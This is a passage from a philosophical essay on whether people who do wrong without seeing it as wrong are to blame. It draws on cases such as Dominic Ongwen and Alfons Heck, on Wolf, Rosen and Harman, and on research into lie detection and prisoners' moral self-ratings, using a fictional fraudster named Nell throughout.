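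Euphemism, one of Bandura's forms of moral disengagement, is a sign of awareness for a different reason. Wieland remarks that if the torturer enjoyed cruelty, she would have no reason to disguise what she was doing. A mild word suggests that a plainer one would have bothered somebody. But it may have bothered only the person who first chose the mild word, as may have happened with "placing" in Nell's family.

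Laws against critics are harder to dismiss as evidence of knowledge. In the 1830s several slave states in the American South made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writings. These laws show that the lawmakers had heard the case against slavery. They may also suggest that the lawmakers doubted their own case, since people who were sure of it might have allowed debate. But the lawmakers feared revolt, especially after Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia in 1831, and a government may ban a book that it sincerely believes to be false and dangerous. The laws made the next generation less likely to hear the case against slavery, and so may have kept children ignorant of arguments their parents knew.

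Victims also protest. Slaves pleaded, ran away and sometimes rebelled, and an owner who saw this had strong evidence that they minded being enslaved. But he could explain it away. In 1851 an American doctor, Samuel Cartwright, described running away as a disease of slaves, which he called drapetomania. A planter who believed him could watch people flee year after year without concluding that they objected to slavery.

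Each sign is more convincing when the innocent explanation doesn't fit. A euphemism in a private diary, for example, isn't there to deceive the police. A planter probably knows more than he admits if he blames disease when his own slaves run away but understands at once why a white prisoner would escape. Records this detailed are rare for antiquity, but some recent lives are better documented, especially when a court has examined the records.

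### Dominic Ongwen

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group in northern Uganda led by Joseph Kony, abducted Dominic Ongwen on his way to school in 1987, when he was about nine. He became one of its commanders. In 2021 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted him of 61 crimes that he committed as an adult between 2002 and 2005, including murder, rape, sexual enslavement and using child soldiers.

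The ICC's sentencing decision (2021) describes Ongwen's childhood. A boy abducted with him remembered him as calm and well behaved before the abduction. The LRA beat the boys during their training and showed them the killing of a captured escapee as a lesson. Ongwen told the court that his captors had forced him to kill people and to eat beans mixed with their blood, and that he had collapsed. Around 1991 he heard that his parents were dead, and wept. By 1996, when he was about eighteen, he was rising through the ranks. In August of that year he abducted a girl, raped her the same day and made her his so-called wife.

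His lawyers' main defences were mental illness and duress. JusticeInfo's *ICC trial of Dominic Ongwen* reports that the lawyers relied heavily on his fear of the supernatural powers that LRA members attributed to Kony. The judges rejected both defences. The ICC's summary of the sentence (2021) states that Ongwen had no mental disease at the time of the crimes and was in full possession of his mental faculties. The ICC's *Ongwen case* records that the appeal judges upheld this finding and unanimously confirmed the conviction.

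Under the court's statute, a mental disease excuses a defendant only if it destroys his capacity to appreciate what he is doing, to appreciate that it is unlawful, or to control himself. The judges found that Ongwen had these capacities. A healthy man who sincerely believed that his massacres were justified would have them too, so the finding doesn't settle whether Ongwen knew he was doing wrong.

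The testimony of Catherine Abbo, a psychiatrist whom the prosecution called, comes closer. She concluded that Ongwen had reached the highest, "post-conventional" level of moral development. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used this term for people who can judge by general principles and not only by the rules of their group. If Abbo is right, Ongwen could have judged the LRA's orders by a standard other than its own. But she thought that he had perhaps not fully exercised this ability before he became a top commander, and she based her assessment on documents.

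What Ongwen said about himself may be better evidence. A witness described a peace meeting around 2004 at which Ongwen threatened to kill people and kept complaining that his education had been interrupted. At his sentencing, according to DW, he called himself "the first victim of child abduction". He clearly understood that abducting a child seriously wrongs the child, at least when he was that child. He might still have thought that the children his own fighters took were a different matter, much as Nell would be outraged if someone robbed her aunt. But unlike Nell, who has never been in the customers' position, Ongwen had been in the children's, so it is much harder to believe that he saw nothing wrong.

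The claim of duress is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Ongwen was corrupted without knowing it, because a man who kills only for fear of punishment presumably doesn't think the killing is fine. But defence lawyers choose arguments to help their client in court, so this one isn't a reliable guide to what Ongwen believed at the time.

The judges did count Ongwen's childhood when they set his punishment. According to the ICC's judgment on the sentence appeal, the prosecution asked them to reduce the sentence by about a third. Lawyers for the victims opposed any reduction. The judges took his abduction into account for every crime and gave him a joint sentence of 25 years. The World Future Council's *International Criminal Court continues series of judgments condemning crimes against child soldiers* quotes them as saying that his childhood "in no way justifies" the crimes but makes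 life imprisonment excessive. One judge wanted 30 years, according to *ICC Sentences LRA Leader to 25 Years*. A majority upheld the sentence on appeal. Journalists for Justice reports that Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza dissented, arguing that Ongwen had not stopped being a victim when he turned eighteen.

The sentencing judges also observed that the LRA abducted many children, that only a small minority rose as steeply as Ongwen did, and that others in similar circumstances had made different choices. This is reasonable evidence that other choices were possible, but weaker evidence of what Ongwen knew. Some of the others may have risen less because they were worse soldiers or because they died young.

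Ongwen lived at home for nine years before the LRA abducted him, so his case is closer to Owen's than to Nell's, except that Owen joined freely. The children whom LRA fighters fathered in the bush would be closer to Nell's case.

### Alfons Heck

In his memoir *A Child of Hitler* (1985), Alfons Heck, who was born in 1928, describes growing up on his grandparents' farm in Wittlich, a small town in the Rhineland. He remembers taking in Nazi lessons from his first year at school as naturally as he drank his milk. He joined the junior branch of the Hitler Youth at ten and was a high-ranking leader at sixteen.

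Heck also had a Jewish friend, Heinz, and was in the town in November 1938 when stormtroopers attacked the synagogue and Jewish shops. He recalls being stunned by the brutality but also excited. A boy with him threw a stone. Heck writes that after that night no German old enough to walk could claim not to know that the Jews were being persecuted.

He is probably right about that, but a boy can know that people are persecuting his neighbours and believe the neighbours deserve it. Heck's teachers had given him a reason to believe this by telling him the Jews were a danger to Germany. He was stunned at first, but the excitement, the other boys and his lessons helped him get over it. He says he learned of the death camps only after the war. If so, his ignorance in 1944 was partly factual, though he knew enough to ask where Heinz had gone.

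By his own account, Heck at first thought the Allied films of the camps were fake. He began to accept the truth around the time of the Nuremberg trials, where Baldur von Schirach, the former head of the Hitler Youth, admitted in 1946 that he had educated young people for a man who murdered by the million. Heck would not have believed this from an American, but he had reason to believe it from Schirach. Schirach was on trial for his life and may have wanted to seem repentant, but he had nothing to gain by inventing the murders.

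Heck was in his fifties when he published the book, and by then he knew what the attack on the synagogue had led to. His statement that everybody knew may be partly an adult's judgment of himself at ten, when he saw everything but understood much less of it. He also cannot speak for his classmates, and the survey that Voigtländer and Voth used came too late to show what those classmates had believed as children.

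### Two people who left

Megan Phelps-Roper's church hid very little from her as she grew up. Westboro Baptist Church, in Topeka, Kansas, consists largely of her extended family and is notorious for picketing funerals with signs saying that God hates gay people. She joined her first picket at five. In her memoir *Unfollow* (2019), she explains that she thought of picketing as love, because she believed sinners were going to hell and somebody had to warn them. She could see that the mourners were distressed, but she interpreted their distress as the church had taught her to.

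In 2009 she began defending the church on Twitter, where she met David Abitbol, who ran a Jewish blog. He was friendly and knew the Bible. When they discussed a sign that demanded the death penalty for gay people, he reminded her that Jesus said only those without sin should cast the first stone. He also pointed out that her own mother had had a child outside marriage, and that executed people can't repent. She had no good answer and stopped carrying that sign, but she kept carrying the others.

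A group of elders then took control of the church and treated her mother harshly, and Phelps-Roper began to doubt their judgement about other things. She left with her sister in November 2012, when she was twenty-six, about three years after she started using Twitter.

R. Derek Black grew up in the white nationalist movement. Black's father founded Stormfront, a large white nationalist website, and Black made a children's page for it at about ten and later presented a radio show. In 2010 Black went to New College of Florida and kept this background secret until another student exposed it the following year. Many students then avoided Black, but Matthew Stevenson, an Orthodox Jew, began inviting Black to his Friday-night dinners. At first the guests mostly didn't discuss race. Another student, Allison Gornik, later went through the supposed evidence for white nationalism with Black, including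 claims about race and intelligence, and it didn't hold up. In July 2013 Black publicly renounced the movement in a letter to the Southern Poverty Law Center, an organisation that monitors hate groups. Eli Saslow tells the story in *Rising Out of Hatred* (2018), as does Black in *The Klansman's Son* (2024).

Their doubts began in different ways. Abitbol showed Phelps-Roper that the sign conflicted with a text she already accepted, so she could see the problem without first giving up her religion. Much of what Black had to unlearn was factual. Corrections were available in public libraries, but Black seems to have taken them seriously only after eating with the people they concerned. Both changed their minds over years, one claim at a time, and kept doing some of the harm during that time.

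They also had an unusual amount of contact with outsiders. Westboro wanted publicity, so it put Phelps-Roper in front of thousands of strangers who could answer back. Black lived among other students for months before they knew about Stormfront. Nell talks to outsiders all day, but she chooses the subject and hangs up once they have paid.

### What a few lives can show

At least three of these people seem to have done harm for years while believing that they were in the right, and Ongwen may have. But all of them knew some of what mattered. Heck saw the synagogue attacked, and Phelps-Roper saw the mourners. They mostly lacked the belief that these things were wrong, and some facts that would have made that belief harder to avoid. This partly supports Moody-Adams, since the evidence was in front of them, but it doesn't show that they were choosing not to look. Phelps-Roper argued with critics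 daily, so she doesn't seem to have been avoiding objections.

The memoirs are limited as evidence because their authors wrote them after changing their minds. If people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones, as Markus found, a former believer may remember having doubts sooner than she did. She may also exaggerate how sincere she was, because people forgive a sincere fanatic more easily than a cynical one. Phelps-Roper's old tweets and Black's broadcasts are a useful check because they don't depend on hindsight. They show what the two were willing to say at the time, although someone with private doubts might have said the same things.

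These cases also can't show how common such ignorance is, or how often people overcome it. Publishers are more likely to want a book by the granddaughter who left Westboro than one by a cousin who stayed and never doubted, which few people would buy. A better estimate would come from following everyone born into such a group, including those who drifted away quietly and those who had known since childhood that it was wrong but stayed to be with their families.

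## Whether an unwitting wrongdoer is to blame

Suppose Nell sees nothing wrong with the fraud. When the widower's son traces his father's savings to her and telephones in a fury, she tells him sincerely that she has nothing to be ashamed of. The son will probably think this makes her worse, but some philosophers think it excuses her.

Philosophers mostly agree that an unwitting wrongdoer acts wrongly, but they disagree about whether she is to blame, which means roughly whether it is fair to resent her and hold the act against her. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, illustrates the difference with a kleptomaniac who steals a candy bar. She does wrong, but our indignation should perhaps fade once we learn that she can't control herself. If so, her disorder excuses her, and the question is whether moral ignorance can also excuse someone.

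### The dictator's son

Susan Wolf's "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987) describes JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, Jo the First. His father gives him a special education and lets him observe his daily routine, and JoJo takes him as a model. As an adult, JoJo has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, his answer is an emphatic yes.

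Wolf uses JoJo to argue against a popular account of responsibility. On that account, a person is responsible for an act if it comes from her deep self, roughly the values and desires she endorses on reflection. An addict who hates her craving may not be responsible for giving in to it, but JoJo would be fully responsible for torturing people. Wolf thinks this is wrong because she doubts that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

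Nobody chooses their deep self, so that can't be what excuses JoJo. Ruth, whom the schoolteacher adopted, had no more control over becoming honest than Nell had over becoming a fraudster. Wolf thinks JoJo has an excuse because he lacks sanity, in a special sense. She adapts this sense from the M'Naghten rule, a legal test of insanity based on whether a defendant knew what he was doing and knew whether it was right or wrong. For Wolf, a sane person has the *ability* to know right from wrong and to appreciate the world for what it is, and JoJo's upbringing left him without it. She thinks many slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists were less than fully responsible for the same reason.

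Wolf later developed this into the view that a person is responsible if she is able to do the right thing for the right reason. *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* (Russell, 2024) describes Wolf's example of Rose, a professor who watches television when she should be grading papers. Rose has the ability and nothing stops her from using it, so she is to blame. Someone who does the right thing for the right reason was able to do so, and on Wolf's view she can deserve praise even if she could not have done otherwise. So if Nell's upbringing made both her loyalty and her dishonesty inevitable, she may deserve credit for nursing her aunt but no blame for ruining the widower.

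Wolf's argument also requires that JoJo be unable to know better, but the story shows only that he doesn't know better. Nell seems able to tell right from wrong in general, since she disapproves of cheating at cards and would be outraged if someone robbed her aunt. She could still be unable to see one particular wrong, a kind of partial insanity that Wolf allows for. But Wolf concedes that we often can't tell how hard it was for someone to act differently.

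### How people judge JoJo

Wolf expects her readers to agree that JoJo is not responsible. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) found that their students didn't agree until someone stressed how isolated JoJo was. When the discussion turned to a real dictator's son, Uday Hussein, the students went back to blaming him.

Faraci and Shoemaker then ran a survey at Bowling Green State University. Each student read one of three stories and rated how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). One story left out his childhood. In another, his father raised him in a country cut off from the outside world. In the last, he had the same childhood but spent a year abroad at twenty-one, learned that other leaders treat their subjects with respect, and went home to torture people anyway.

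In a later experiment, Faraci and Shoemaker asked about Tom, a racist who spits on a black man who has fallen. In another version of the story, Tom helps the man.

| Story | People asked | Average blame (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| JoJo, childhood not mentioned | 30 | 5.8 |
| JoJo, brought up by his father in isolation | 30 | 4.77 |
| JoJo, same childhood, then a year abroad | 30 | 4.93 |
| Tom, taught to respect everyone, racist by choice | 84 | 6.68 |
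| Tom, taught racism on an isolated island | 84 | 5.4 |

In both experiments a bad upbringing reduced blame by a little over one point, which is a real difference but far from a full excuse. Everyone assigned the isolated JoJo at least some blame, and the most common rating was 6.

So Wolf can't treat JoJo's innocence as obvious to everyone, but her theory could still be right. The stories didn't say that JoJo was *unable* to learn that torture is wrong, and many participants probably assumed that he could. The samples for the JoJo stories were also small and came from one university. Even a much bigger survey would show only what people think, which may be mistaken.

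If people had been excusing JoJo because he had never met a different morality, they should have blamed him more once he had spent a year abroad and met one, but their ratings hardly changed. This surprised Faraci and Shoemaker. They suggest that people may have thought a year abroad was not enough to undo what he had learned as a child, though they admit that a larger sample might have shown a difference.

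Faraci and Shoemaker's preferred explanation for both the lower blame and Tom's extra praise is that people allow for how hard it is for someone with such a childhood to see what is right. They compare this to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. A man who has heard since childhood that it is a duck will struggle to see the rabbit, so we don't think badly of him if he fails, and we are impressed if he succeeds.

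In an OUPblog post, Shoemaker describes later work that suggests a different explanation. People held someone more responsible for an act the more they thought it expressed who he really was deep down. If they also tend to think that everyone is good deep down, they will think that JoJo's bad upbringing hides his true self, but that Huckleberry Finn's kindness to Jim comes from who he really is. This would be a strange reason to excuse Nell, who has been like this for as long as she has had a character and may have no better self underneath.

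### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen think ignorance excuses far more people than Wolf thinks it does. They start from ordinary mistakes of fact. In one of Rosen's examples, Ed is walking in the woods and strays onto private land. He is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them. He could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office beforehand, but nobody expects a walker to do that. Whether Ed is to blame for trespassing seems to depend on whether he is to blame for not knowing he was doing it.

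The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out how this thought leads to a regress. In outline:

1. Someone who does wrong without knowing that it is wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. People can't simply choose what to believe, so she is to blame for not knowing only if her ignorance came from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not asking a question.
3. She is to blame for that earlier act or failure only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing.
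4. If she didn't know, we have to look for an act that is earlier still.
5. The search can end in blame only at an akratic act, one she did against her own judgement.
6. So she is to blame for a wrong act only if it was akratic or resulted from an earlier akratic act.

Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, retells Rosen's example of a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she forgot to double-check the chart. She didn't know that the blood was the wrong type, and because she wasn't thinking about the chart, she didn't know that she was failing to check it either. She is to blame if she knew that she tended to forget such things and that she should ask someone to remind her, but didn't bother. But if she had no reason to expect that she would forget, the argument implies that she is not to blame for the transfusion.

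Rosen and Zimmerman apply the same reasoning to moral ignorance. Rosen describes Smith, an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons to go to college but not for his daughters. If asked why, he would have said "because they're girls", as would everyone he took seriously. He treats his daughters unfairly, but Rosen thinks it would have taken unusual insight for him to see it. If he understands later, he should feel terrible, much as a driver would after injuring a pedestrian through no fault of his own, and he should apologise and make amends. But Rosen thinks it would be unreasonable to blame him.

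Nell's call to the widower wasn't akratic, because she thought he deserved to lose his money. So we have to ask whether she is to blame for thinking that. When she was sixteen, a school friend asked what her family sold, and she changed the subject. Perhaps she should have wondered why, but she believed she was being loyal. When she was eight, she asked whether the old man would be sad, and her mother sent her to bed. She soon stopped asking, but an eight-year-old is hardly to blame for that. If no act in her past was akratic, the argument implies that she is not to blame for any of her calls.

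This could change after she watches the programme about savings fraud. If she decides she ought to read the solicitors' letters, and then doesn't because she is afraid of what is in them, not reading them is akratic. She could then be to blame for later calls she would not have made if she had read the letters.

Owen knew from the start that the bonds were a fraud. If he also believed that he shouldn't keep the accounts, he acted against his own judgment in his first year and is to blame for it. By forty he sees nothing wrong with the work, so he is to blame for the brochures only if he lost his scruples through something he knew he shouldn't do. On the strict version of the argument, he must also have realised at the time that it would probably leave him unable to see that the work was wrong. If he stopped opening the complaints file because it kept spoiling his sleep, that might qualify.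 But if his scruples faded without any such act, he became less to blame for his work even as he became a worse person.

That is hard to believe. Even more surprisingly, the argument implies that most blame is undeserved or at best a guess, because people rarely do wrong while consciously thinking that they shouldn't, and it is hard to tell from outside when they do. Many philosophers take this as a sign that one of the argument's steps is false. It is some evidence of that, but people may well blame each other too much, so the critics still have to find the false step.

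### Doubt and arrogance

Step 1 doesn't hold for someone who is unsure. Elizabeth Harman, developing an objection of Alexander Guerrero's, imagines Alice, who puts a white powder in Bob's coffee while thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. It is cyanide, and although Alice didn't know that, she is obviously to blame, however she came to be unsure. So at most, people are excused by a false belief, not by a mere lack of knowledge. If Nell sometimes lies awake wondering whether the customers deserve it, and still rings the next one in the morning, she is taking a chance with other people's savings.

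This still leaves the Nell who sleeps soundly. William FitzPatrick agrees that she is to blame for her calls only if she is to blame for her ignorance, but he denies that this blame must trace back to an akratic act. His example is Mr Potter, the businessman in *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his ruthless methods are merely aggressive. Potter may never have knowingly neglected to think about the matter, but he may have dismissed objections because he was arrogant, lazy or incurious. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for his ignorance if we could reasonably have expected better of him, given his abilities and opportunities.

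According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy replies that we can reasonably expect a person to do only what he could decide to do by reasoning from his own point of view. Potter thinks his critics aren't worth listening to, so it makes sense for him to ignore them. He also doesn't think of his arrogance as a vice, so he has no reason of his own to correct it.

Elizabeth Harman objects instead that FitzPatrick makes moral knowledge look too easy. She imagines a businessman whose brother calls his practices ruthless. This bothers him, and he discusses it at length with his brother and others, but he concludes that economic progress always has casualties. He is wrong, though he has been neither lazy nor incurious, so if he is to blame, it can't be because he didn't think about it enough.

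Levy's reply may well excuse Potter, but it does less to excuse Nell, who already has reasons of her own to doubt what her parents taught her. From those reasons she could conclude that she should open a solicitor's letter, without accepting anything her critics say. If she never does because she can't be bothered, FitzPatrick seems right to blame her. But this applies much less to Nell at sixteen, when she was answering the telephone because it was her turn, than to Nell at thirty, when she has had years to put those reasons together.

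### Caring too little

A more radical reply is that moral ignorance was never an excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, ask why Zimmerman thinks someone must be to blame for her ignorance before she can be to blame for what she does while ignorant. The reason can't be a general rule that people are to blame for what they do in a state only if they are to blame for being in it. A wrongdoer is usually on Earth when she acts, which isn't her fault, and nobody thinks this excuses her.

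Zimmerman thinks ignorance is special. In a comparison quoted in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness* (Mason, 2015), he says that an angry person can know that she should not be doing what she is doing, while someone ignorant of that can't. This is true, but it helps Zimmerman only if a person has to know that her act is wrong to be blameworthy for it, which his critics deny.

Elizabeth Harman thinks that factual ignorance excuses for a different reason. In one of her examples, Anne stirs cyanide into Bill's coffee, blamelessly believing that it is sugar. Nothing Anne knows counts against her, since as far as she can tell she is making coffee. In another, a man who grew up in a Mafia family believes that he owes nothing to anyone outside it. He knows that most people disagree but thinks they have been deceived. He kills a shopkeeper who won't pay for protection and, unlike Anne, knows that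 he is killing someone.

Harman suggests that an act is blameworthy if it comes from caring too little about what matters morally, whether or not the person thinks it matters. On this view, *de re* awareness is enough for blame. The same lack of care can make the false moral belief blameworthy, even if the person formed it responsibly. Nell is to blame if she knows that the widower will lose everything and thinks that is fine, but she may have an excuse if she thinks it is fine only because her parents convinced her that the state will refund him.

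Alvarez and Littlejohn add that the opposing view gives morality odd priorities. Under that view, a man who extorts money from vulnerable people could be blameworthy if he thinks this is immoral, but excused if he doesn't. He would be blamed for ignoring the label "immoral" rather than for ignoring the people.

Many philosophers find Harman's view unfair. Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame someone who blamelessly believes that there is no compelling reason against what she is doing. FitzPatrick, who would blame many more people than Rosen would, agrees that wrongdoers deserve blame only if it was reasonable to expect better of them. Harman accepts that people like her Mafia killer have had bad luck, because their circumstances made them morally bad, but she still thinks they are to blame. Matthew Talbert goes further and denies any unfairness. Even if a wrongdoer could not have known better,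 her act can express the judgement that her victim doesn't matter, and he thinks the victim may fairly resent that.

Part of the disagreement may be about what blame is. The widower's son is right if he thinks Nell had little regard for his father, and her upbringing doesn't change that. But if blaming her means that she deserves to suffer, it matters a good deal that she had so little chance to become someone else. Gary Watson similarly distinguishes attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to a person if it shows what she is like, and she is accountable for it if others may fairly make demands on her and hold her to them. As Russell notes, Wolf dismisses JoJo's kind of responsibility as superficial, while Watson thinks attributability is also a core part of responsibility.

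### A Nazi education and a terrible childhood

Robert Adams thinks people can deserve reproach for attitudes they never chose. In "Involuntary Sins" (1985), he considers a graduate of the Hitler Youth who holds the vicious beliefs his teachers gave him. Adams thinks these beliefs are morally reprehensible no matter how the young man acquired them, and even if he never has a chance to act on them, because they are part of who he is morally. If he is also a victim of his education, he has a special claim to mercy. But he still deserves reproach, because mercy is for people who are at fault.

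Adams doesn't think it follows that anyone should punish him, because he holds that punishment, unlike reproach, is appropriate only for what people do voluntarily. This makes his view easier to accept, but it also raises the worry that his "reproach" is only a low opinion, like the one we might have of a man who is bad at arithmetic. Adams can answer that hatred is directed at people and bad arithmetic isn't. He also limits this sort of responsibility to people who have enough information to appreciate what their attitude is about. A boy who had never met a Jew and had heard only lies about them might not have enough. Alfons Heck, who had a Jewish friend and watched the attack on the synagogue, probably did. Nell's only information is what she hears on the telephone, which includes people crying.

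Watson's "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) is about the murderer Robert Harris. In 1978, Harris and his brother stole a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego to use in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. Readers who learn only this tend to feel pure outrage. Watson then describes Harris's childhood. His father beat him, his mother rejected him, and he spent years in youth detention, where other inmates raped him. His sister remembered him as a sensitive little boy.

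Watson doesn't think the second story cancels the first. We feel sympathy for the boy and outrage at the man, and it is difficult to feel both at once because the boy became the man. The childhood also makes readers wonder what they would have become in his place, which makes it harder to look down on him. Watson sees a further problem with blame itself, which is partly a way of addressing someone and seems to presuppose that he can understand what people are demanding of him. Harris's evil may have been so extreme that he could not understand this, in which case it would begin to look like an excuse. Watson leaves this uncomfortable tension unresolved.

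Harris isn't a clear case of moral ignorance because, as Mason points out, he claimed to know right from wrong. People who hesitate to blame him are moved by what he suffered, and this is where he and Nell differ most. Nobody beat Nell. Her family loved her, sat her at the table with everyone else, and taught her a trade. If Harris is excused because he was a victim, that excuse barely applies to Nell. But if he is excused because his childhood stopped him from seeing other people properly, Nell could be excused too, partly because her family's kindness gave her every reason to believe them.

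Mason distinguishes two sorts of blame. Ordinary blame is for people who act against what they know to be right. The other sort is for people whose moral ignorance is itself a form of ill will, and Mason thinks unfortunate formative circumstances can undermine this sort of blame. On this view, Owen in his first winter is open to ordinary blame. Nell is open at most to the other sort, and her childhood counts in her favour, though it is debatable whether a happy childhood among thieves is unfortunate in the way Mason means.

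### Reproaching someone who is not at fault

Even if Nell is not at fault, the widower's son may have a good reason to shout at her. Cheshire Calhoun argues in "Responsibility and Reproach" (1989) that it can be right to reproach people who are not at fault for what they did. She focuses on sexist customs that feminists had recognised as wrong while most people still thought them normal. When nearly everyone makes the same moral mistake, it is hard to fault any one person for making it. But if critics excuse everybody who doesn't know better, they will seem to be permitting the custom. Critics who reproach people tell them that the custom is wrong, push them to change it, and treat them as capable of changing.

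An obvious objection is that this uses people. Reproaching someone normally means telling her that she is at fault, and if the speaker doesn't believe that, he is being unfair to her for the sake of a lesson. He could just explain what is wrong. Calhoun's best answer is probably that explanations are easy to ignore. Nell has heard many times that fraud is wrong, and it has made little impression on her.

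Whether reproach works better is a factual question, and the answer probably varies. Friendly outsiders seem to have done more than hostile ones to change the minds of Megan Phelps-Roper and R. Derek Black. But these are only two cases, and the earlier hostility may have made them readier to change. The son should probably say what his father lost before he says what he thinks of Nell.

Calhoun is also writing about mistakes that a whole society makes. Almost everyone outside Nell's family already knows that it is wrong to steal from pensioners, so excusing her would hardly give the public permission to do it. But it might give permission to her family, who are making the calls.

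### Blameless and unsafe

Whether Nell is to blame depends on what she knew, what she could have found out, and how hard it would have been to find out. Deciding whether to trust her requires predicting what she will do next, and her past is only evidence for that prediction.

Rosen describes Gus, who has taken a drug that removes his self-control and makes him violent. When an old lady jostles him on the subway, he punches her. If someone drugged him against his will, he may well not be to blame. He is still dangerous until the drug wears off, but after that he is as safe as he was before.

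If Nell is blameless, it is because she can't see, or could not reasonably have learned to see, what is wrong with taking an old man's money. Unless something changes, she will see it no better next week, and her excuse will still apply. In this respect she may be more dangerous than an akratic fraudster, who knows she is doing wrong and might one day lose her nerve or confess. Mason distinguishes being bad, which depends on a person's intentions, from being blameworthy, and a careful investor has to worry about whether Nell is bad, even if she is not to blame.

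The kind of ignorance behind an excuse affects whether the wrongdoer is likely to stop. If Nell is ignorant only of the facts, showing her a bank statement could remove both her excuse and the danger. But if she has seen the statements and thinks the customers deserved what happened to them, the better her excuse is, the less reason there is to expect her to stop.

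## What an agent's account of itself can show

Nell meant it when she told the widower's son that she had nothing to be ashamed of. A self-report, meaning anything an agent says about its own values, motives or conduct, can be sincere and still false. The son probably assumed she was lying, since most people who take an old man's savings know they are doing wrong.

### Lying, self-deception and sincere error

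A liar says something she believes to be false. Suppose an old friend asks Owen in his first winter how the new job is going, and Owen says it is ordinary bookkeeping for a savings firm, though he knows it isn't.

Self-deception is harder to define. If Owen deceives himself just as he deceives his friend, he has to know the truth to hide it, and not know it to fall for the lie. Donald Davidson thought something like this was possible, because a mind can keep contradictory beliefs apart. Alfred Mele, in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), argues that ordinary self-deception is simpler. A person wants something to be true, the wish biases how he treats the evidence, and he ends up with a false belief although his evidence better supports the opposite. Owen might keep rereading the one letter that mentions insurance, skim the forty that don't, and conclude that the customers are insured. On Mele's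 account he has deceived himself, even if he never believed the truth.

A sincere error can be explained without supposing that the person wants the belief to be true. At sixteen, Nell believes that the customers are rich, and her only reason is that her family has told her so. By thirty, she has seen the programme about savings fraud and has a living to protect, so she may be deceiving herself to keep a belief that began as an error.

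One way to tell the three apart is to imagine promising the speaker immunity and a reward for the truth. If Owen is lying, he can tell the truth at once. If he has deceived himself, he might come to see the truth once his livelihood no longer depended on his answer, though probably not right away. Nell at sixteen would give the same account as before, even in her diary.

### Why catching liars does not help

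Lie detection is meant to find a difference between what a person says and what she believes. Nell says what she believes, so she would pass even a perfect lie detector test. Whether a self-deceiver like Owen would pass depends on which account of self-deception is right. If part of his mind still holds the true belief, he might show some strain. If Mele is right, he could pass as easily as Nell.

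People are poor at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. If a typical judge heard a hundred liars and a hundred honest people, he would accuse 47 of the liars and 39 of the honest people, so about 55 per cent of his accusations would be correct.

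Unaided judges have done no better in more recent results. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, they were right 46 per cent of the time, which did not differ reliably from chance, and they made an accusation in fewer than one case in five. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and people who narrowly escaped fraud, attributes part of the difficulty to a habit of presuming that others are truthful. The habit is sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, say judges fail mainly because lies leave only faint signs in how people behave.

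Judges can do better if they ignore most of those signs. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, had people judge whether written alibis were true. Without guidance, people were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Other participants rated only how detailed a statement was, or how many of its details could be checked, and their ratings distinguished lies from truths with 65 to 70 per cent accuracy. In a small test with live interviews, interviewers who relied on detail classified 79 per cent of 44 people correctly.

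Nell would do very well on this test. She can describe the nights with her aunt down to the dose of the medicine, and the district nurse would confirm it. The interviewer would correctly conclude that she was telling the truth. But a stranger who heard she had passed might think he could trust her with money, when the test had shown only that she believed what she said. He would be more tempted to make that mistake if the lie detector were more accurate.

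### How people rate their own morality

Most people think well of themselves, including many with an obvious reason not to. In *Behind bars but above the bar*, Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014) asked prisoners to compare themselves with the average prisoner and the average member of the community on nine traits. The prisoners rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine. They also thought they were more moral, kind, honest, trustworthy and compassionate than the average member of the community. The exception was obeying the law, on which they thought they were about average.

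A man in prison for burglary may well be kinder than his neighbours. But prisoners as a group are unlikely to be unusually honest, and they can hardly be as law-abiding as everyone else. Some may have lied to make a good impression, some may have deceived themselves, and some may simply have been wrong. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of self-deception in a follow-up, *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*. They gave questionnaires to 85 men in two British prisons, most of them there for sexual offences, and to 67 men living in the same area. Each man named his own worst trait and compared himself with other people on it. The prisoners thought they had improved since their crimes and expected to improve further. They also thought their own crimes were less planned and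 less in character than the average prisoner's. Prisoners who claimed more improvement, and who denied more about their crimes, rated themselves more favourably on their worst trait relative to the average person outside prison.

This is consistent with self-deception, since the men with flattering opinions of themselves also tended to treat the evidence in a flattering way. But this is a correlation, and some of the men may really have changed. Taylor and colleagues also consider sincere error, in which a person is so far below average on a trait that he lacks the insight to judge it. Lying is a less likely explanation than it would be in an interview, because most of the men filled in the questionnaire in private, although they might reasonably doubt that anything they write in prison is private.

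People outside prison overrate themselves too. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2017) had 270 people rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, competence and sociability. Almost all of them irrationally inflated their moral qualities, and by more than they inflated their competence or sociability.

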